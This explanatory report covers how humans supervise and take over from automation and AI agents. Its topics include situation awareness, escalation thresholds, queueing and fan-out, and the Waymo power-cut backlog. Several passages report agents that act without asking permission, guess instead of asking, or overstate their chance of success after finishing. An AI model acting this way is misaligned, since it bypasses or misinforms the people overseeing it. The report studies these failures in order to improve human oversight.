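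Participants with the AI responded faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, faced fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on situation awareness and on a measure of overall performance, and they recovered the plant about as often as the other group. When several alarms came at once and the reactor began to overheat, they found it hard to recover the plant and follow the recommendations precisely.

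The loss of awareness is uncertain, although the lumberjack effect would predict it. Awareness increased according to the experiment's summary but fell according to the detailed comparison. The comparison relies on questionnaires, including SART, whose formula as printed equates understanding with the demand on attention minus the supply. Taken literally, this would lower a participant's score simply because the AI made the task easier. The other awareness index tended to rise with the number of alarms, which is also odd if a high value means the participant has the plant under control.

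Abbas and colleagues treat their comparison as exploratory, and it did not test how well people take over from a failed AI. The experimenters considered the AI's recommended settings essentially optimal, so participants were usually right to follow them. A useful next experiment would give some participants a wrong setting, or switch off the advice during the alarms, and measure how long they took to notice and recover.

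### Whether situation awareness predicts performance

Accounts of the lumberjack effect attribute people's poor recovery to a loss of situation awareness. Critics object that such explanations can be circular. For example, an investigator might say that a supervisor closed the wrong valve because he had lost awareness. If the only evidence of that loss is the error itself, the explanation adds nothing and can't be disproved, because it would fit any mistake.

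Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring awareness separately from the outcome, for example by asking the supervisor about the tank before the controller fails. The 2014 meta-analysis did this only in part. Besides results from SAGAT and questionnaires, it counted some errors, such as missing a critical event or following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. Researchers cannot then attribute those errors to poor awareness, because the errors were their evidence for it.

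Even taken at face value, the experiments do not consistently link worse takeovers to lower awareness. In two experiments with a strong trade-off between routine work and recovery, awareness also fell clearly as automation increased. But in another, manual performance after a breakdown declined with each increase in automation, while awareness did not change. People may lose something they need for a takeover, such as practice or readiness to act, without scoring lower on these awareness tests.

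The concept of situation awareness still has strong defenders. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) responds to de Winter and Eisma, who had cited a 2004 critique by Dekker and Hollnagel as a reason to doubt the concept. The article says that a 2008 reply by Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan thoroughly refuted that critique. It also rejects de Winter and Eisma's use of a finding by Bakdash and colleagues that measures of situation awareness correlate only weakly with performance.

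In some experiments, people with better situation awareness took over faster after a problem with the automation. The meta-analysis of 87 studies mentioned earlier also found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. Defenders can use these findings to answer the criticism that situation awareness is only a label for mistakes, at least where researchers measured awareness and performance separately. The findings do not show that awareness caused the better performance, because skilled people may be better at both.

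A moderate association is also a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person is ready to take over. Suppose the correlation were 0.4 and both measures followed a normal distribution. About 63% of supervisors with above-average awareness would also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That difference is enough to help a designer compare two displays across many people, but not to justify letting a forklift hand over control because its operator has answered three questions correctly.

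The association may also depend on what the questions cover. Most tests cover the process, such as temperatures, positions and flows, whereas Wickens and colleagues emphasise awareness of how the automated system is functioning. A tank supervisor may know the exact level, pressure and flow but not that the controller has stopped acting on them.

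## Whether the AI or the supervisor can tell when a handoff is due

A machine can call its supervisor in time only if it recognises that it needs help, and AI agents built on language models are often bad at this. If the controller doesn't call the tank supervisor, he has to notice for himself that it has stopped acting on its readings, and he needs experience to judge when to step in.

### When a call is worth its cost

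Suppose an AI agent is about to send a shipment to one of two addresses on file. Choosing the wrong one costs 2,000 dollars, and having a person check costs 10 dollars of his time. If the person is always right, the agent should call him whenever

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a call

Here that means a chance of error above 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate. Their proof treats the person's answer as correct by definition. That is reasonable when the task is to predict which film someone will prefer, but a person checking an address can be wrong.

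If the supervisor picks the wrong address 1.5% of the time, a call costs 10 + 0.015 × 2,000 = 40 dollars on average, and the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2%. The agent should therefore call less often when the supervisor is more likely to make the wrong decision.

The rule also requires the agent to be calibrated, so that when it reports a 2% chance of error, it is wrong 2% of the time. Suppose it reports 0.2% when the true chance is 2%. It calculates an expected loss of 4 dollars, less than the 10-dollar cost of a call, so it ships without asking. The true expected loss is 40 dollars. Over 1,000 such shipments, errors would cost 40,000 dollars on average, whereas calls to a perfect checker would have cost 10,000. The opposite mistake costs less in this example, because an agent that reports 2% when the true chance is 0.2% spends 10 dollars on a call to avoid an expected loss of 4.

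With the checker who errs 1.5% of the time, the agent's overconfidence adds no cost, because calling for a check would also have cost 40 dollars. Calibration therefore matters most when the person is much more reliable than the agent.

### How differently language models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on yes-or-no predictions about recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most runs, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, so the researchers could separate a model's caution from its confidence in its own predictions.

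Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose. But the accuracy at which a model escalated half of the time, its implicit threshold, varied enormously:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

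These values come from straight lines fitted to the data. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Model size did not predict caution, as the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If a haulier replaced one model with another, its dispatchers could receive hardly any calls, or far too many.

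When the prompt left out the accuracy, the researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. This inferred confidence was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred confidence averaged 80%, close to its average accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points underconfident about loans and up to 27 points overconfident about toxic comments. A company therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of decision it delegates.

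Telling a model how heavily errors are penalized can help it decide when to escalate. In one test, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the model should have escalated when its chance of being right was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without being told the penalties, 64% when told, and 79% when it also reasoned at length before deciding. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both the penalty information and more reasoning.

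After training on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on the film task, which was not part of the training. But the prompt still supplied the model's accuracy. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same four-to-one cost ratio it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time on the two tasks tested. It had learned to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error. The shipping agent would have the same problem, because nobody can tell it that its true chance of error is 2%.

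### Doubt before and during a job

Longer jobs give an agent more chances to notice that something is wrong, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that agents overestimated success even after the work was finished. Three models each attempted 100 software repairs, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The estimates made afterwards averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (actual success rate 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). *Blind Spots* (2026) found that before starting command-line tasks, models overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points.

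The more serious difficulty is telling which jobs will fail, since a company could correct a constant overestimate by subtracting it. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each repair. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell slightly more on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. Across the three models, in random pairs of one successful and one failed repair, the successful one had the higher estimate only 49% to 64% of the time, depending on the model and stage, while guessing would give 50%. A supervisor who took over whenever the estimate dropped would therefore interrupt repairs that were going to succeed almost as readily as those that were going to fail.

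Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With the GPT model, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so a supervisor would be called more often without the agent being any better at picking out the bad repairs.

Training may help an agent predict its failures better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In text-based simulations, a small model learned to signal earlier which tasks it would fail, without completing fewer tasks overall. The gain came from telling hard tasks from easy ones, not from telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. A dispatcher could use such a signal to assign hard jobs to a person from the start, but it might not show when a normally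 easy job was going wrong.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends the cost rule to a whole job. The agent keeps updating its estimate of eventual success and defers when deferring has a greater expected benefit than continuing. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated. The agent defers to a stronger model, which, unlike a human supervisor, does not have to interrupt other work.

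### Permission and written rules

Sometimes an agent should call a human even when it is sure of the facts, because the decision is not its own to make. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably take this to include moving a file to the bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but it needs permission to delete the file permanently.

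Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios of this kind, each with a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 of the scenarios, they also had to do the task themselves with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging the proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

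The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. For example, the models that used tools did not see a proposed action, and their instructions never mentioned permission. Even so, a company that tests an agent by asking what it would do in described situations could badly overestimate how often the agent will call a supervisor at work.

The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy made the right decision explicit, reaching 97% to 100% accuracy. A haulier could therefore require its agent to call a supervisor before cancelling a confirmed booking, however confident the agent is. This rule would avoid the calibration problem for that action, but it wouldn't help in situations that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, which is how unplanned handoffs often begin.

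### Recent errors as a warning

A supervisor can also judge an agent by its recent errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models each error as temporarily raising the expected rate of further errors, because the agent may build on its own false information. As an invented example, suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, each error adds 0.5 an hour to that rate, and the addition halves every 30 minutes. An error costs 200 dollars, and a supervisor who prevents every error costs 50 dollars an hour. The supervisor should then be in control whenever the rate is above 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 errors an hour. A single error raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.6, so the supervisor takes over. If no more errors follow, the rate falls back to 0.25 after about 52 minutes, and the supervisor can return control.

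The full model adds a penalty for each switch and lets the person choose how closely to check the agent's work. Only one part of it has been tested against real data: whether past errors help predict new ones. In 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 benchmark runs, predictions improved when they took earlier errors into account. This evidence is preliminary because the error labels in the recorded sessions are provisional and the test sessions contained only 52 incidents.

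The results on when to take control come entirely from a simulation, whose designers chose how errors spread and how well checking stops them. A policy learned in this simulation scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in control the whole time, but it depended heavily on the designers' assumptions. When each run began with the AI in control, tripling the tendency of errors to cause more errors raised the person's share of time in control from 0.9% to 73.6%. A plant would have to measure how its own AI's errors cluster before it could use such a policy.

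The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every error promptly, which is not true of silent failures. A supervisor who relied on the error count would then trust the agent more the longer its errors stayed hidden.

### Planning ahead to give more notice

An agent that calls only when it is already in trouble leaves the supervisor little time. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose to predict handoffs by planning ahead, with an automated car as their example. The system would work in four steps:

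1. A planning program simulates what the car intends to do, using a simplified model of the road and of actions such as changing lanes.
2. A second program compares the predicted situations with descriptions of dangerous ones and rates how critical they are.
3. If it finds a critical situation, the planner looks for another course of action that avoids it.
4. If there is none, the car asks the driver to take over well before it reaches the problem.

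The third step can make the handoff unnecessary. The fourth gives the driver more time to respond. Suppose a yard tractor will reach a locked gate in 4 minutes and has no other route. If it calls its remote operator now, and he needs the 51 seconds from the earlier example before he can touch the joystick, he will be ready about 3 minutes before the tractor gets there.

Wiehr and colleagues designed a simulator study to compare an ordinary warning beep with an early request, a later explanation, or both. Their paper reports no results, so it does not show that drivers would make good use of the extra time an early request gives them.

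A planner can predict only problems that its model of the world includes. It can anticipate the locked gate if someone has entered the closure in the yard's schedule, but not torn wrap on a pallet that no camera has seen yet. Software agents face a similar limit. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in software and database tasks and gave agents a way to ask for it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so even careful questions at the start would have missed them.

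Early calls may also be unnecessary, because a predicted problem may go away. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) suggests a partial remedy for agents that lack information. They can ask early, keep searching while they wait, and withdraw the question if they find the answer before the person gets to it. This works well for a question in an inbox, but withdrawing a call does not undo the interruption for a supervisor who has already left another job to look at a tractor's cameras.

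### When people step in without a call

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examines how people decide to help a robot that has not asked for help. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. In each one, the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route, and participants could intervene once by marking a point for it to drive to. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had moderate knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced.

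Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced participants. They reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced participants gave it time to free itself. The researchers continued the simulation from each intervention to measure its effect. The robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

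Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediate ones. Only 19 people answered this question, but the result suggests that a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that he chose the right moment.

An operator can reduce the average delay by waiting before he helps a stalled robot. Suppose the robot frees itself within 20 seconds half of the time, and the operator needs 60 seconds to free it. If he starts at once, the robot always loses 60 seconds. If he waits 20 seconds first, it loses at most 20 seconds half of the time and 80 otherwise, an average of no more than 50. He also intervenes half as often. This holds only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, so waiting suits a stopped robot in a tunnel better than a tank that is filling up.

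In one of the tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made no serious mistake until late in the mission, when it went back into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot was still moving, so the sign that novices relied on most, a stopped robot, was missing.

The experiment included only five experienced people, and everyone knew that the robot might need help, unlike a supervisor on a quiet night shift. The statistical analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, so the differences are less certain than the reported p-values indicate.

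Experienced people sometimes step in more often than new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which new users interrupted about 5% of the agent's work steps and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users approving each step beforehand, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced people in both settings leave the machine to work until they see a real problem.

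Most participants in the tunnel experiment, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That preference makes sense when the robot can detect that it is stuck. The robot that returned to the old tunnel detected no problem, so nothing prompted it to ask.

### Late calls and needless calls

An agent can fail to call when it should, or call when it need not. Trinh and colleagues measured both errors. Recall is the share of information gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. On the database tasks, the results were:

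| Model | Recall | Precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 39% |

The same models completed 86% to 91% of the tasks when they were given all the information at the start. The GPT models mostly guessed instead of asking, while Gemini asked about more of the missing information but also asked many irrelevant questions. The "human" was another language model that always had the right answer, so these results do not include the delays and mistakes of a real supervisor.

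Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures in a single score:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. A smaller model trained to raise this score asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on. But the score gives precision and recall equal weight, which few companies would want. In the shipping example, one wrong address costs as much as 200 needless calls.

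A call can also be correct but too late. Suppose the tank's controller spends 6 minutes trying to resolve its conflicting readings before it calls. The supervisor then has 10 minutes to respond instead of 16. If the drill times follow the log-normal curve assumed earlier, about one response in seven would be too late, compared with one in 50 for an immediate call. But some conflicts would resolve within those 6 minutes, so calling immediately also means more needless calls.

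When problems are rare, an AI agent can easily make more needless calls to its supervisor than necessary ones. Suppose 10 of a warehouse's 1,000 daily jobs need a person. If the agent calls the supervisor for 9 of those and for 5% of the other 990 (about 50), only 9 of the 59 calls, or 15%, are necessary. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong in about five of every six calls may soon start approving jobs without looking.

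By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people stop paying close attention over time and calls this "approval fatigue". This is a developer's account of its own product, written to introduce a feature that replaces many of the requests. The 93% figure does not prove inattention, since careful users would also accept most requests if most were harmless. Still, the account fits the flight-simulator evidence that people with other work to do monitor automation poorly.

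If needless calls make the supervisor careless, they also raise the threshold for calling him. Suppose they raise his error rate on the shipping addresses from 1.5% to 4.5%. A call then costs 10 + 0.045 × 2,000 = 100 dollars on average, and the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. A company that made its agent call at the slightest doubt could therefore find that many of those calls are no longer worth making.

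A warehouse could find out which calls it can drop by recording how often the supervisor changes anything, separately for each reason the agent gives. If the supervisor has approved the last 500 calls about smudged labels unchanged, the agent could probably handle those alone. But the warehouse should first have someone check a sample of those approvals, because a supervisor who has stopped looking would also have approved all 500.

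## How many machines one supervisor can take over from

A supervisor can deal with only one call at a time, so other machines have to wait even when every call is necessary. The tank supervisor's response was already slow, and 5 minutes of work on another unit made it too late. Such delays become routine when one person covers 40 machines, but automation saves labour by giving each person many machines to supervise.

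### Fan-out

The usual starting point is fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is what the person must put in to get it working properly again, and in most cases it depends directly on the time this takes. Measured in time, the formula is:

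fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a forklift runs for 59 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out (the number of forklifts one supervisor can handle) is 59 ÷ 1 + 1 = 60. While the supervisor helps one forklift, the other 59 are running. This leaves the supervisor no spare time and works only if the forklifts need help exactly one minute apart. Sixty is therefore an upper limit, and a warehouse that assigned 60 forklifts to each supervisor would have a permanent queue of forklifts waiting for help.

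The formula can also give a higher number of machines for a worse design. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A supervisor could then oversee more forklifts, but each would do less work. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, since the person has to remember what each one was doing. An interaction time measured with two forklifts will therefore probably underestimate the time needed for each interaction with 20.

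Neglect time is also hard to measure. A robot may be moving quickly towards its target while entering a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything. People who distrust a robot also step in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. A warehouse that counts only the time between a forklift's calls for help will miss failures that don't trigger a call, such as a pallet put in the wrong lane. The forklift needs attention from the moment it makes that mistake, even if it runs for another hour without calling.

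Measuring fan-out directly is one way to avoid these problems. The experimenter can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working on average. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, then solve the equation above for interaction effort. For example, if a person keeps five robots going and each can run for 8 minutes alone, the interaction time is 8 ÷ (5 − 1) = 2 minutes. This includes thinking time, which a record of mouse clicks would miss.

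### Waiting in a queue and waiting unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for the supervisor:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs help. If a machine runs for 10 minutes and needs 1 minute of help, the original formula gives a fan-out of 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. If the machine also spends half a minute in the queue and a minute unnoticed, the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 5.

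The extended formula makes more sense as a limit on stopped machines than as a budget of the supervisor's time. As a time budget, it counts some minutes twice, because while one machine waits in the queue, the supervisor is helping another. In the example, each machine is out of action for 2.5 of every 12.5 minutes, or a fifth of the time, so in a fleet of five, one is out of action on average. This limit is stricter than requiring only that the supervisor can keep up.

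The formula is also somewhat circular, because waiting time depends on how many machines the supervisor already has. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

In the test, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The software had four versions, and a different group of three people used each one. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and another showed it as a timeline. A third added advice on how to avoid busy periods. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

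Most of the waiting occurred because supervisors had lost awareness of the situation. Waits of this kind averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for the interactions themselves and 35 seconds for queues. With these waits included, the estimated number of drones one person could supervise in the harder session fell by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. People who received advice on busy periods became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help.

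These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment did not observe how performance changed as the fleet grew. Cummings and Mitchell also counted time as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, although he may have been working out what to do.

The distinction still matters for design, because an alert can shorten the unnoticed wait if the machine detects its own problem, but it does not shorten the wait in the queue. When supervisors have to spot problems themselves, the number of machines they can handle may also vary from person to person. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, had people watch videos of two robots and then explain why their gaze had moved between views. The patterns differed between people and scenarios, but the study covered only two robots and did not test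 how many a person could handle.

### Forty machines and one supervisor

Suppose 40 warehouse machines each call once an hour on average, and a call takes the supervisor 1 minute on average. He has 40 minutes of work an hour, so he is busy two-thirds of the time. If the calls arrive at random and their lengths vary in the way queueing models usually assume, with many short calls and a few long ones, then:

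average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average handling time

For 40 machines, this is (2/3) ÷ (1/3) × 1 = 2 minutes. The wait grows much faster than the fleet:

| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait before he starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The model assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate however many machines are waiting. Stopped machines cannot make new calls, so it overestimates the longest waits. But the basic pattern is sound and explains why the fan-out of 60 is unusable. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This supervisor would reach 70% at 42 machines.

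Waits also vary widely around the 2-minute average. The supervisor answers a third of calls immediately, but about one in eight waits more than 5 minutes. In an eight-hour shift with 320 calls, seven or eight wait more than 10 minutes. A forklift standing safely with its forks down can wait that long. If one of the 40 machines is the tank's controller, a 5-minute wait makes a late response much more likely, so the supervisor should answer calls in order of deadline rather than arrival.

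When two supervisors share all 40 machines, the average wait falls from 2 minutes to about 7.5 seconds, and only about one call in 5,000 waits more than 5 minutes. If each supervisor has a separate set of 20 machines, the average wait is 30 seconds, because one supervisor may be idle while the other has a queue. But supervisors may know their own machines better. If that familiarity cuts the average call from 60 seconds to about 49, machines are running again as quickly as they would be with a shared fleet.

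The value of a second supervisor depends on what a stopped machine costs. With one supervisor, an average of two machines are stopped at any time, either waiting for help or getting it. With two supervisors sharing the fleet, the average falls to 0.75. The second supervisor therefore adds the output of 1.25 machines, which may not cover the extra wages in a warehouse. Output is the wrong measure of a second supervisor's value at a plant where a long wait can cause an accident.

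### What switching adds

Switching between machines takes time, because the supervisor has to recall or find out what the next one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and count it as part of the interaction. They could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when a supervisor selected a drone but not when they understood its situation.

When a supervisor is busy, even a short reorientation can make machines wait much longer. If it adds 15 seconds to each call from the 40 machines, the supervisor is busy 83% of the time and the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 6.25. If it adds 30 seconds, calls take up the whole hour and the queue grows without limit. A handoff briefing that saves 15 seconds of searching therefore helps every machine in the queue as well as the one that called.

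A supervisor could switch between different kinds of problem less often by handling similar calls together, such as all the unreadable labels. This is reasonable if the machines can wait safely, but it would be a mistake to delay a machine with a short deadline just to group calls.

### A forklift built for construction sites

Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, measured how much help an automated off-road forklift needed. At an outdoor test site, it moved pallets around on the ground and loaded and unloaded a truck. The truck and loading zones were always in the same places. In 303 minutes of automatic operation, the forklift loaded 84 pallets and needed 25 interventions, or 4.8 an hour. People controlled it manually for only 13 minutes. A professional with more than 20 years' experience did the same work in 83% of the time the automated system took.

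More than two-thirds of the interventions occurred because the collision-avoidance software requires a person to clear every possible collision it detects. An ordinary site worker could handle these by checking that the way was free and pressing a button once. About a quarter of all interventions needed a trained forklift operator, for instance after a failed attempt to pick up a pallet. One needed a robotics engineer because satellite positioning had failed. That intervention took 10 of the 13 minutes, so the other 24 averaged 7.5 seconds.

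On these figures, the forklift ran for about 12.1 minutes between interventions, and interventions lasted 0.52 minutes on average, which gives a fan-out of about 24. Without the positioning fault, the fan-out is about 102. The estimate depends too heavily on one event in five hours to be a safe basis for a staffing ratio.

Rare long calls also lengthen waits more than would be expected from the average call length. Suppose one supervisor covers ten such forklifts and handles every fault himself. He is busy only about 42% of the time, and the model used for the 40 machines would give an average wait of 22 seconds. But if one call in 25 takes 10 minutes and the rest are short, the average wait is nearly 3 minutes, because any forklift that calls during the long repair has to wait for it to finish. If he can pass the long repairs to an engineer, the average wait falls to about a second. Having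 the right specialist on call may therefore help more than adding a second general supervisor.

The 7.5 seconds would not apply to a remote supervisor, because the people who helped this forklift were on site. The remote operator of the yard tractor in an earlier example needed 51 seconds before he touched the joystick. Adding those 51 seconds to each short intervention reduces the fan-out from 102 to about 14.

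The forklift also needed more help in dry weather, with 5.9 interventions an hour in sunshine and 5.8 under cloud, compared with 2.5 in rain. In sunny weather, dust triggered the collision avoidance and direct sunlight made pallets harder to detect. All the forklifts in a yard would be exposed to the same dust and sun, so they would need more help at the same time. A company that staffed for the average of 4.8 interventions an hour would have too few supervisors on dry days.

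### When the calls have the same cause

Queueing models usually assume that machines run into trouble independently of one another. This is reasonable for torn wrap on a pallet but wrong for a network fault, a faulty software update or a power cut. If a fault stops all 40 warehouse machines at once and each still takes a minute to restart, one supervisor reaches the last machine after about 39 minutes, and the average wait is 19.5 minutes instead of 2. With two supervisors, the last machine waits about 19 minutes.

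The warehouse would need seven supervisors to reach the last machine within 5 minutes. On a normal day, each would have less than 6 minutes of work an hour, which is expensive and makes it harder for them to stay vigilant. A better plan is to keep a few supervisors at their desks and have others on site who can leave less urgent work when needed.

Some designs make simultaneous handoffs more likely. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) describes four robots without their own navigation sensors that drove through six aisles watched by 30 cameras. One server did all the perception, planning and control, and sent the robots commands over Wi-Fi. This makes each robot cheaper, but a failure of the server or Wi-Fi would leave all four without guidance. Robinson and colleagues note that the computing could be spread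 over several servers, which would limit the effect of a server fault but not a Wi-Fi fault.

Calls can overwhelm a supervisor even when they are spread out over time. Suppose a fault makes each of the 40 machines need help after 20 minutes instead of about an hour. The supervisor can answer 60 calls an hour, so each machine gets help once every 40 minutes. In that time, it runs for 20 minutes, waits for about 19 and gets help for 1, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

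### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo carries passengers rather than goods, but its cars also refer uncertain cases to remote staff. The cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed.

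Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. This is Waymo's own account, though the backlog reflects badly on the company. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said it had established these confirmation procedures during early deployment. By the time of the outage, it had more than 2,500 cars across several metropolitan areas. Confirmation requests that supervisors can easily handle for a small fleet can create a backlog in a large one.

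In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the problem an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the queue. Still, the software determined how often the cars sent confirmation requests, and absorbing the surge through staffing alone would have been expensive.

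Stanford CIS notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as independent. In a warehouse, a supervisor should likewise help the forklift blocking the mouth of an aisle before the three stuck behind it, even if its request came last.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, for a total of nearly three hours.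 These figures are second-hand, and some cars may have stopped for reasons other than slow remote help, such as ordinary congestion.

Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, who developed the extended fan-out formula with Mitchell, responded to the outage by calling for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. In July 2026, after gridlock involving Waymo's cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A holiday crowd, like a power cut, affects many cars in the same streets at once.

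Backup staff would shorten the queue of calls, but a fleet can also avoid many of them. A supervisor who has established that the traffic lights are out across a district could confirm the four-way-stop rule for every car there at once. The cars would still have to watch for cross traffic and call about anything else unusual. The operator could also keep new trips out of the district once the queue passes a set length, before stopped vehicles begin to block each other. A port could apply the same rule to yard tractors when an area has a network fault.

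### Supervising several AI agents

Companies can add AI agents without buying more machines, so they can run far more agents than one supervisor can attend to. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing agents means deciding where to direct human attention, while overseeing conventional software mainly means giving it commands. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a coding agent that ran for 25 hours and experiments in which several agents worked in parallel. In their proposed software design, agents pause at set checkpoints until a person gives permission, clarification or other input.

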